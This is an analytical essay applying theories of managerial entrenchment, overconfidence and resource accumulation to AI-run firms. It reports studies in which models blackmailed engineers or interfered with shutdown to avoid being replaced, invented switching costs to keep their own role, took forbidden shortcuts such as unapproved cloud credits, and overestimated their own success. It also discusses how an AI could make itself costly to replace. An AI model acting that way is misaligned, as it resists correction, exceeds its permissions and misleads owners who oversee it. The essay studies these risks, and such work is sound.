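The model casts doubt on a well-known piece of evidence for entrenchment. In *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) measured the ratio of market value to the cost of replacing assets at 371 large American companies. The ratio rose with directors' ownership up to 5%, fell between 5% and 25%, and rose slightly at higher levels. Morck and colleagues interpreted the decline as a sign that managers in that range were entrenching themselves.

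Aggarwal and Samwick show that managers who are reluctant to invest could produce the same fall. Owners have reason to give the strongest incentives to the managers whose preferences distort investment most, whether those managers want to invest too much or too little. But strong incentives expose managers to risk, and owners have to compensate them for it, so owners do better to leave some of the distortion in place. Companies with the strongest incentives can therefore perform worst in either case.

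To tell empire-builders from managers who avoid effort, a researcher has to look at investment as well as performance. When stronger incentives go with better performance, managers had probably been investing too little if investment is also higher, and too much if it is lower. Aggarwal and Samwick examined the five best-paid executives at each of about 1,500 American companies from 1993 to 2001 and found that performance and investment both rose with incentives, which fits effort avoidance better than empire-building.

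The conclusion depends on their model being right. They also discuss a later study by Hennessy and Levy, which rejected shirking in favour of empire-building, but it had far fewer observations and used a founder's presence as chief executive to identify likely empire-builders. Because the result is an average over 1,500 companies, some of them may have engaged in serious empire-building. Still, the evidence as a whole gives owners little reason to assume that a secure manager will expand. Takeover defences are therefore a poor predictor of growth, though they show that a manager has less to fear from the owners.

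### Staying in charge without a career

An AI has no shares or career to lose, so it doesn't directly face the pressures on the younger executives in Gormley and Matsa's study. But an owner could accidentally recreate one of those pressures by putting a heavy penalty for bankruptcy in the AI's objective. The AI would then have reason to buy steady, unrelated businesses, even at a price that left the owner poorer. The quiet life also depends on human preferences. Software has no reason to find a plant closure unpleasant, although AI agents can be passive for other reasons.

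Entrenchment depends much less on having a career. Shleifer and Vishny deliberately did not specify whether managers want wealth, fame or perquisites, and asked only how managers would put themselves in a position to get it. An AI can also lose its position, because the owner can replace it with another model. Staying in charge would let it keep working towards whatever goal it has, which is why theorists often list self-preservation among the instrumental goals that very different agents would share. In Shleifer and Vishny's formula, the term for extra pay would instead measure how much a lower chance of replacement helps the AI achieve its goal.

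That value exists only if the AI expects a successor to serve its goal less well. An AI that cared only about the owners' wealth, and judged its successor accurately, would hand over to a better model. Shleifer and Vishny similarly note that a human manager with a large enough stake might sell the firm to someone who could run it better. An AI would resist a better successor if its goal differed from the owners', or if it wrongly believed it was the better manager.

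The AI would also need some way to make itself costly to replace. If the replacement is an exact copy with access to the same records, the incumbent has no advantage. If the replacement is a newer model, it may be more capable, so the incumbent's advantage would have to come from knowledge of the particular firm. An AI that had written the firm's software and kept its customer records in a form that only it could use would be like Shleifer and Vishny's secretary. Renting more computing power would be more like hiring workers, since a successor could use or cancel it.

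This could happen without any intention to entrench. Another model might struggle, for example, to take over the code and rules that Steve, Skyfall AI's system, has built up as it works. Owners can check for this more easily with an AI than with a person, because they could give a second model the same records and see how well it ran a copy of the business. One of the remedies Shleifer and Vishny suggest is generous severance pay, which can make managers less keen to entrench themselves, but an AI has no use for the money unless it serves the AI's goal.

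### How AI models respond to replacement

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study in which models from several developers faced fictional ethical dilemmas. Some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, but no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in that test. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, so the results show what the models were capable of more than how they would normally act.

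In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the blackmail may have had little to do with instrumental reasoning. They think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, which did not prepare it for acting on its own. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An AI imitating fiction could harm a firm as much as one making a calculated attempt to stay in charge, but its behaviour would be a poor guide to when an AI would entrench itself.

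Kutasov and colleagues also warn against relying on a perfect score, because training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can improve its result without improving its behaviour elsewhere. They trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never used blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models.

Results on shutdown vary just as widely. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply, but in only 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. Some researchers think models in such tests are confused by conflicting instructions rather than protecting themselves. The sharp drop after a clear instruction supports this view, but it doesn't explain the seven runs in which o3 still interfered.

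A later test comes closer to a decision a firm might face. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a better one. Each model judged the same case once as the incumbent and once as the proposed successor. Thirteen of the models favoured their assigned system in more than 40% of cases. As incumbents, they invented switching costs and operational risks, whereas Shleifer and Vishny's managers have to create real switching costs. As successors, the models dismissed the same costs as negligible.

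The bias was greatest when the successor was only slightly better, which is also when caution is most reasonable. In those cases, models with no stake in the decision often preferred to keep the old system too. As the successor's advantage grew, these neutral models came to favor it, but the most biased incumbents still resisted. Their resistance therefore went beyond ordinary prudence, although they may simply have been arguing for the role they had been given, as a salesperson would. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures models' choices, not their motives.

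Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 78% for a version of Grok 4, and bore no clear relation to general ability. A low rate did not always reflect good judgement. In a separate comparison using real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models that had scored lower, so an owner who followed its advice would lose a good manager. Some models resisted less when told that the successor was a refined version of the incumbent. They may have treated it as likely to carry on their work, but the same result could come from a sensible belief that a similar system is easier to install.

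Researchers have also produced this kind of argument on purpose. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. As a university help-desk assistant, it recommended keeping itself available while the university moved its accounts, citing its accumulated knowledge of users' problems and the risks of the transition. A long-serving human manager might make the same argument, and it might be correct. The experiment shows that training can produce such arguments, but not how often they arise without such training.

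*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous tendencies in AI and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that the tendency exists. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, and even the models that Migliarini and colleagues tested are older than the best ones now in use.

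The comparison with human entrenchment is weakest on timing. The manager Shleifer and Vishny describe spends the owners' money years before anyone proposes a replacement, whereas the AI models in these experiments reacted to a replacement already under discussion. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence about the advice an incumbent AI might give than about how it would invest, so an owner considering replacing an AI manager should get the estimate of switching costs from someone else.

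## Hubris

Hubris here means too much confidence in one's own judgement. An overconfident manager expands the firm to make the owners richer, but is wrong to expect that it will. Unlike an executive who expands a firm for pay, prestige or a safer job, this manager need not gain anything that the owners do not. Strictly, this is not an agency problem, because the manager's interests do not conflict with the owners'.

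Bebchuk and Grinstein's condition for expanding shows why the difference matters. Suppose growth brings no extra pay, but the chief executive, whose shares are worth *αW*₀, overestimates the owners' return *ρ* by an amount *ε*. The executive expands if

*αW*₀(*ρ* + *ε*) > 0

which means whenever *ρ* is above −*ε*, however many shares the executive holds. With *ε* at 2%, any expansion that costs the owners less than 2% looks worthwhile. A larger shareholding restrains an executive who expands for pay, but it does nothing about an honest mistake. Someone who owned the whole company would make the same one.

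### Why the winning bid tends to be too high

Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, proposed hubris as an explanation for why acquiring companies' shareholders often lost money when a takeover was announced. A buyer has to estimate what the target is worth, and will sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low. If the target is a listed company, it already has a market price, and its shareholders won't sell for less. A buyer whose estimate is below that price makes no offer, so the mistake goes unseen, while a buyer whose estimate is above it goes ahead. Completed takeovers therefore come disproportionately from the high guesses, even if buyers' estimates are right on average.

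Suppose a company is worth its market price of $100 million and a takeover would add no value. Five potential buyers value it at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. Their average is correct, but only the last two have reason to bid. They compete until the price passes $110 million, and the most optimistic buyer pays at least $10 million too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. It can happen even with only one bidder, because the market price acts as a competing bid.

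A careful buyer would allow for this. If *P* is the market price and *s* is the buyer's own estimate, a sensible valuation is

*P* + *k*(*s* − *P*)

where *k* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the buyer's estimate deserves to be trusted when it disagrees with the market. With *k* at 0.25, an estimate of $120 million justifies paying no more than $105 million. Hubris amounts to acting as if *k* were 1. Roll's phrase for it, which *Acquisition Premia* quotes, was "the overbearing presumption of bidders that their valuations are correct". When there are rivals, the buyer should go lower still, because winning reveals that everyone else thought the target was worth less. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* gives the example of an oil company bidding against a dozen others for an offshore lease. In such an auction, the winner should expect the prize to be worth substantially less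 than its own estimate.

A fall in the buyer's share price is weak evidence that the buyer overpaid, because investors also learn about the buyer's own business from a takeover announcement (de Bodt, Cousin and Roll, 2016, *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A Contests*). A company may be making a good purchase because its business faces new competition, and its shares will fall if investors had not known about the competition. De Bodt and colleagues therefore tested the bids directly. A higher premium over the market price makes a takeover more likely to succeed but less profitable if it does, so a bidder who maximises expected profit should stop raising the premium where the two effects balance. In 1,935 completed takeovers between listed American companies from 1994 to 2014, the average premium was 42%, and bidders on average offered more than the profit-maximising amount.

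That is better evidence of overpayment than of hubris. De Bodt and colleagues also link the overbidding to conflicts of interest, and their evidence that bidders neglect the winner's curse is only indirect. They cite studies on both sides and describe the debate as open.

### Executives who bet on themselves

How executives handle their own money reveals something about their confidence. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, looked at stock options, which let an executive buy the company's shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant. Most last ten years, and the executive can use them after four. Chief executives cannot sell these options or legally hedge them by short-selling the stock, and their pay and career already depend on the same company. So once the shares have risen far enough, it is prudent to exercise the options, sell the shares and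 invest the money elsewhere.

Some chief executives put off exercising stock options that are already profitable. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as "Longholders" if they had, at least once, held an option into its final year when the shares stood at least 40% above the exercise price. For options held to expiry, the shares stood a median of 253% above the exercise price.

In a sample of 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, Longholders made at least one acquisition in 16% of company-years, compared with 11% for other chief executives. Their odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher. They were especially likely to buy businesses in other industries. Their companies' shares lost an average of 0.90% relative to the market over the three days around an acquisition announcement, compared with 0.12% for other acquirers.

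The measure separates hubris from the pursuit of pay or prestige. Executives who knew that their acquisitions were bad for shareholders should have wanted to own as little of the company as possible, and so would have cashed in their options early. Acquisitions made with spare cash could reflect either motive, because overconfident executives also find them tempting. They think investors undervalue the company's shares, so they dislike paying for acquisitions with new ones. Longholders' odds of acquiring were about twice those of other executives at cash-rich companies and about one and a half times those of other executives at the remaining companies, though the difference between the two groups of companies could be chance.

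To test whether Longholders knew something good about their companies that investors did not, Malmendier and Tate checked whether waiting to exercise their options had paid off. They found that the average Longholder would have done no worse by exercising a year earlier and buying an index fund. The link between being a Longholder and making acquisitions was statistically significant only among those who had lost by waiting, although the difference between losers and winners was not significant. Longholders also kept making extra acquisitions after their options had expired, when private knowledge about the next deal could no longer have been a reason to hold them.

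An executive might also hold options out of loyalty or because the board wants a public show of commitment, and the two would look much the same from outside. On board pressure, Malmendier and Tate argue that if holding options were a convincing signal that a deal was good, investors should have welcomed Longholders' deals more than others', but they did the opposite. This reply is less complete, because they admit that they have no direct evidence against the possibility that the board wrongly believes in the signal, or that investors would have reacted even worse without it.

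For their second measure, they counted articles in five leading business publications that called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic", and compared that count with the number that used words such as "cautious", "frugal" or "steady". Executives the press portrayed as confident tended to hold their options longer and made more acquisitions.

In a 1997 study of 106 large acquisitions, Hayward and Hambrick found that acquirers paid higher premiums when the press had recently praised their chief executive, when the company had recently performed well, and when the chief executive scored highly on a measure of self-importance. The pattern was stronger when the chief executive also chaired the board or when many directors were insiders. Shareholders lost more when premiums and signs of hubris were greater, which suggests that the chief executives' talent did not justify the higher premiums.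 However, *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016) found that celebrity chief executives tended to pay smaller premiums, except when their companies' results had departed from the industry average.

### Vanity and error

These studies combine two things that can occur separately. Praise can make executives vain about their judgement, and executives can give their own estimates too much weight. Vanity can cause this error, but the error costs the owners money whatever its cause. In the formula above, *k* could be too high because of a flattering magazine profile, or because the decision-maker has never found out how its earlier estimates turned out.

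An AI has no obvious reason to want flattery, but it still has to act on uncertain estimates. Suppose it examines projects that would all exactly break even, and its estimates are typically 10% too high or too low. The best of 10 such projects will appear to earn about 15%, and the best of 1,000 about 32%. An AI can examine far more projects than a human staff could, so if it trusted its estimates without correcting for this effect, it could make larger errors than they would.

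Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, put language models into simulated auctions and told them only to maximise expected profit. When the prize was worth the same to every bidder, all five models showed a worse winner's curse if the winner paid its own bid than if it paid the runner-up's, as people do. GPT-4o's winning bids lost money on average, and lost more as the number of bidders grew. But when each bidder knew its own separate value for the prize and the winner paid the second-highest bid, people tended to bid too much, while most of the models that missed the correct bid went too low. The models are now old, and their mistakes did not consistently favour buying.

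### How well AI models predict their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested something closer to a business decision. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each to write a piece of code. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if its code worked and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

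Every model overestimated its chances of completing contracts. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so the poor results came mainly from overconfidence, the part of hubris that doesn't require vanity. With experience, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts. They had become only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete. GPT-4.1 had the same kinds of failure but kept accepting too many contracts.

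Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to judge finished solutions to 100 difficult programming tasks.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were overconfident about both their own solutions and those of another developer's model, so something like pride in their own work did not explain these gaps. GPT rated its own solutions more highly, but Gemini also preferred GPT's. Telling a model to look for bugs before giving its estimate cut the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. A firm could do the same by having a second AI argue against each large investment. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad solutions almost equally, which would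 help a firm set a budget but not choose between projects.

Later models have the same problem to different degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that every model it tested was overconfident before starting command-line tasks. The gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

Models can also be underconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.5 was three-quarters of the way through a task, the average estimate of its chances of success had dropped to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their own scores by about 20 points, but the newer Claude Opus 5 underestimated its score by more than 10. Models in the same tests mostly overestimated how long tasks would take, whereas people are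 known for underestimating it.

The evidence so far comes from tasks that a computer or a grader can mark, which are very different from buying a company. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, studied a task closer to an executive's work. They asked GPT-5.4 to play the finance chiefs of particular companies and predict 6,075 answers that the real ones had given to a survey between 2002 and 2025. The model's average optimism about the American economy was 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 60.1 for the finance chiefs. The study can't show which forecast better, because it compared the model's answers with the executives' opinions and deliberately left out what happened to the economy. The model also received many of the executives' earlier answers, with instructions to treat them as a guide to each person's optimism. The study therefore provides little evidence about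 an AI's own forecasts, but it does suggest that an AI told to think like an executive could reproduce that executive's bias.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

An AI has no stock options to hold too long, so Malmendier and Tate's main measure of overconfidence does not apply to it. Press portraits also stop being a useful measure, because a magazine that calls an AI brilliant is describing a product, and nobody has shown that such praise raises the AI's estimates. But the praise may make the owners more confident in the AI and lead them to approve larger investments with less checking.

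Owners can instead compare the firm's recorded forecasts with what happened. Forecasts that keep turning out too high are already a sign of overconfidence in human managers, and owners can spot them without knowing the cause. Before each decision, the AI would record what it expected to spend, what it expected to receive and when. If funded projects brought in only about 95 cents for each dollar it had forecast, the AI would be overestimating their proceeds by about 5%. Like a human manager who made the same error, it would fund projects that earn too little.

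The test suits an AI-run firm because such a firm can record thousands of small forecasts. Suppose individual results typically differ from their forecasts by 30%. After four acquisitions, the average error would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points, so a 5% bias would be too small to detect. After 400 decisions, the uncertainty would fall to about 1.5 points and the bias would be detectable, unless something like a recession had pushed many of the results in the same direction.

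A good record on small decisions may not carry over to large ones. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied widely even between prediction tasks that used the same data, so an AI that forecasts advertising results well could still misjudge an acquisition. Within one subject, though, the models' errors often ran in the same direction, and an owner can correct for that by scaling the forecasts up or down. Training may also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training an AI agent's stated confidence against its results made that confidence a reliable early signal of success or failure.

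A track record also applies to only one version of a model. The change from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reversed the direction of the error, so an owner who kept scaling forecasts down after the upgrade would have made them worse. The owner could test the new model on old decisions with known results, as long as the model does not know those results. To keep their model from using later information, Graham and colleagues told it to ignore anything after each survey date. Its forecasts for early 2020 showed no sign of the coming pandemic, which is encouraging but is only one case.

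The AI should not be able to edit the record. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept their timer and grader outside the agents' environment, and a firm could store its forecasts in a similar way. Rewarding the AI for beating its forecasts would be a mistake, because it could beat them by forecasting low. The comparison also cannot show whether forecasts were too high because of an honest error or because the AI wanted the money, but the owner has reason to cut the budget in either case.

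Excessive caution is harder to detect, because a rejected project has no outcome to compare with its forecast. Suppose a project would pay back five times its remaining cost if it succeeded. It is worth finishing if the chance of success is 27%, but an AI that estimated the chance at 17% would abandon it, and the accounts would never show the loss. Owners can get some idea of such errors by checking forecasts whose outcomes will be known anyway, such as next month's sales forecast or the cash forecasts in CEO-Bench, a business simulation for AI models. They could also fund a few rejected projects on a small scale and see how they turn out.

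## Accumulating resources as a means to other ends

Pay, prestige, job security and overconfidence all explain a firm's growth in terms of its manager. But organisations also gather resources for reasons that have little to do with who runs them. A hospital with modest, sensible managers may still stockpile supplies, merge with a neighbour or build up a reserve fund, because it needs resources to keep working.

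### Growth without a self-interested manager

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organisations depend on outsiders for resources they need, such as materials, money and customers, and that whoever controls those resources gains influence over them. The dependence is greatest when a resource is essential and few others can supply it. An organisation can reduce it by finding more suppliers, giving a supplier's executive a seat on its board, or buying the supplier. A bakery that gets all its flour from one mill might pay more for the mill than the mill's earnings justify, so that nobody can cut off its supply.

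James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) described how organisations use "buffering" to protect their central work from disturbances. A factory, for example, keeps stocks of steel and finished goods so that production can run steadily when deliveries and orders are irregular. How large a buffer should be depends on what a stoppage would cost. An organisation that cares only about continuity will hold more than its owners would like, because the owners also care about the money tied up in it. Thompson also expected organisations with spare capacity to look for new business.

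Armen Alchian's explanation, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), works even if nobody wants the resources. He argued that when nobody can foresee the future, the firms that make a profit survive competition, whether through skill or luck. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knew which road had them could predict where travellers would still be driving without knowing anyone's plans.

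Large reserves could spread among firms in the same way. Suppose 50 firms hold large reserves and 50 hold small ones, and each recession destroys 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. After three recessions, about 36 firms with large reserves and 11 with small ones remain, even if no manager changed policy. Such competition also eliminates wasteful firms, so it favours large reserves only while their benefit to survival outweighs their cost.

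None of these explanations involves a salary or a career, so all three could apply to an AI-run firm. They also suggest a less selfish reading of Donaldson's finding that managers maximised the purchasing power at their disposal.

### The theory of instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently unless this tendency was explicitly counteracted. He called such tendencies drives, but the argument applies even to an AI that feels nothing.

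*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates how an agent can seek resources as a means to other ends, using a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot has reason to acquire both. It can't win games while unplugged, so it also has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. Money and survival matter to the robot because they help it win, even though neither is part of its goal.

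The robot also has reason to be efficient. A better search method requires one investment and then helps in every later game. Omohundro also argues that an agent should move resources between uses until an extra unit contributes equally in each, which he calls the resource balance principle. If another dollar of hardware would win more games than another dollar of tuition, the robot should dismiss a tutor, whereas a human manager who enjoys having a large staff might keep the tutor.

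Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are right, an observer who knew nothing about an AI's goal could still expect it to seek money.

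### A model of an agent that allocates resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed this argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model suits a firm well because it describes an agent that divides its resources among separate parts of the world.

The model calls these parts regions, and each region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ. At every step the agent has a pool of resources and decides which of them to commit to each region. What it can do in a region depends on what it has committed there. An action changes the region's state, and it may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. When the agent stops, its score is

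*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

and it chooses whichever feasible plan gives the highest score. The formula gives no points for owning resources, so the agent wants them only for what it can do with them.

The agent is indifferent to a region if *U*ᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it borrows and produces something extra. Their example is solar panels, which later replace the energy used to make them.

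Let *u* be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without any new resources from region *i*. Suppose region *i* offers a cheap lunch, the agent can spare the resources it requires, and the proceeds would make a score above *u* possible elsewhere. If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every optimal plan extracts resources from it. This is because a plan that extracts nothing scores at most *u* elsewhere, and region *i* contributes the same number of points either way, so taking the cheap lunch and using the proceeds elsewhere can give a higher total score.

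The result also applies to an agent that cares a little about the region. If events there can change its score by at most *Δ*, it will still extract the region's resources as long as they let it score above *u* + *Δ* elsewhere.

Suppose an AI runs a company, but its objective covers only the company's delivery service. The best delivery score it can achieve with its present budget is 60. The company also owns a staff club. The AI could spend $10,000 of idle cash to clear the building and collect $30,000 in rent within the month. The extra $20,000 would raise the delivery score to 70, so the AI closes the club. If the owner gives the AI 5 points for keeping the club open, it still closes it, because 70 is more than 65. The AI would keep the club open for 15 points, because 75 is more than 70.

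In a second example from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, each region is a row of digits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. As long as enough 0s remain elsewhere, every optimal plan destroys all the digits, or all but one, in a region the agent is indifferent to. The agent also changes the regions it cares about, turning the 0s there into 1s or destroying them for energy.

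A firm's owners care most about the money in their own bank accounts. An AI scored only on revenue would give that money no weight, so it would keep surplus cash whenever the cash could raise its score. Jensen's managers did much the same, but the AI would not enjoy having power over the money. If its objective counted the owners' wealth in full, the AI would have a reason to pay the surplus out to them.

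In the model, the agent trades with others for as long as trade brings in more than taking their resources would. A firm that faces courts and competitors will usually do better by trading, so the model does not imply that the AI would steal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares stress that this reason to cooperate disappears if the agent becomes much more powerful than everyone else.

They also acknowledge that their agent is close to omniscient and always finds the best plan, so the model may be little help in predicting what a more limited agent would do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that such specific assumptions about regions and resources can give only limited support to a claim about agents in general. The result is more useful to an owner for checking the AI's objective, since the AI has reason to use up anything valuable that the objective leaves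 out.

### Keeping options open

Money is useful partly because its holder can decide later what to spend it on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalised this idea by defining power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. Suppose each outcome is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. An agent with only one possible outcome can expect 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two can expect 2/3, because it will pick the better one.

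Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, the best choice for most goals is the one that leaves more options open. "Most" here means most rearrangements of the values a goal assigns to outcomes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) quantify this with a small example in which an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being shut down. For at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of any goal, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

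An agent has reason to keep its options open only if it looks ahead. If it considers only its next step, it gives no weight to what it could do with those options later.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such counting can predict behaviour. An agent acts on the goal it has, whatever rearranged versions of that goal would favour. If its designers trained it reasonably well, it may never have been likely to acquire one of those other goals. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her, but a person who helps her across the street was not just lucky to avoid becoming someone who would rob her.

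Thorstad also replaces the example's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. The theorem then implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland. If that is a good prediction, designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If it is a bad prediction because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then the number of states was also a poor guide to behaviour in the original example.

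This is a serious problem for predictions that rest on counting options. It is less of a problem for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result, which applies to one particular goal and doesn't depend on how common that goal is.

### Useful things that an agent may not pursue

Thorstad's broader objection is that saying resources would help an agent is a much weaker claim than saying the agent will pursue them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI could have several goals too. Arguments that AI will permanently disempower humanity depend on the even stronger claim that AI systems will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which Thorstad finds the leading arguments do not establish.

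This should reassure owners only somewhat, because an AI could build an empire without going nearly that far. Keeping an extra $10 million in a company's account is legal and common among managers, and an AI could give a respectable reason for it. An AI that had scruples about robbery might still do this.

Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours when told that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad takes this as evidence that language models understand the limits of an instruction. But a model's answer to such a question may not match what it does during a task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on realistic office work. Each task had an official procedure and a useful shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team without finance's approval. The rules forbade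 the shortcut in most versions of the tasks.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. When the researchers blocked the official route, leaving only the shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. So the models usually left a useful resource alone when the rules protected it, but were more likely to take it when they needed it to finish. Because the tasks were short, they provide little evidence about accumulation over months or years. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that observing a shortcut does not establish why a model took it.

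In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he will not try to become one because the attempt would take more time than the wealth is worth to him. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop to gather resources.

To test the general claim, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. In more complicated decisions, he finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. The biases can also be weak. In one example with three acts, the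 bias towards certainty makes the agent's probabilities of choosing them 38%, 33% and 29%, instead of a third each.

The bias towards later choices matters most for a firm. Gallow describes a game in which a new prize appears each day, and the agent can take it and end the game or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent should wait on the first day four times out of five. Holding cash is like waiting in this game. But Gallow shows that the same bias can favour danger over safety. In a game of Russian roulette that offers another decision after every round survived, it favours playing on.

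His finding that an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts concerns one-off decisions, after which the agent has no use for what it has gained. Firms usually acquire things to use later, so the results about sequences of decisions are more relevant. They support a weaker version of the claim, that an AI will often want to keep its options open, and money is one way to do that.

### Why the final goal still matters

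Tarsney's conclusion is more favourable than Gallow's. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent could bring about. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and would give something up or take some risk to get it. Extra money, energy or computing power could come close to this, because each can serve many purposes. An important limit is that, in practice, most choices close off some possibilities as they open others.

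Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then cover every case without more information about the agent's goals. Suppose a firm has four possible futures, and its AI can buy one of two kinds of influence over them. Protection would let it rule out any one future, leaving the other three equally likely. Promotion would let it raise the chance of any one future to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table shows the AI's chance of success with each kind of influence.

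| The AI's final goal | Protection | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the one future it considers a disaster | 1 | 5/6 |
| Reach the one future it considers a success | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An AI that mainly wants to avoid bankruptcy should protect itself against losses, perhaps by holding a large cash reserve. One that mainly wants a breakthrough product should try to improve its chances of developing one, perhaps by spending the same money on research. An observer who doesn't know the AI's goal cannot predict which option it will choose, even if one of them is labeled "more powerful".

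The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want that power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or trying to get it would badly set back its goals. Tarsney thinks the theory may predict relatively little about agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and nobody can gain complete control. Most firms are in that position. An AI that runs a chain of shops cannot gain anything like absolute power, so its behaviour will depend much more on its particular objective.

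### What to expect from an AI-run firm

The theory's prediction about firms therefore applies only if the AI plans years ahead, has an objective that gives the owners' wealth too little weight, and can keep improving its results by using more resources.

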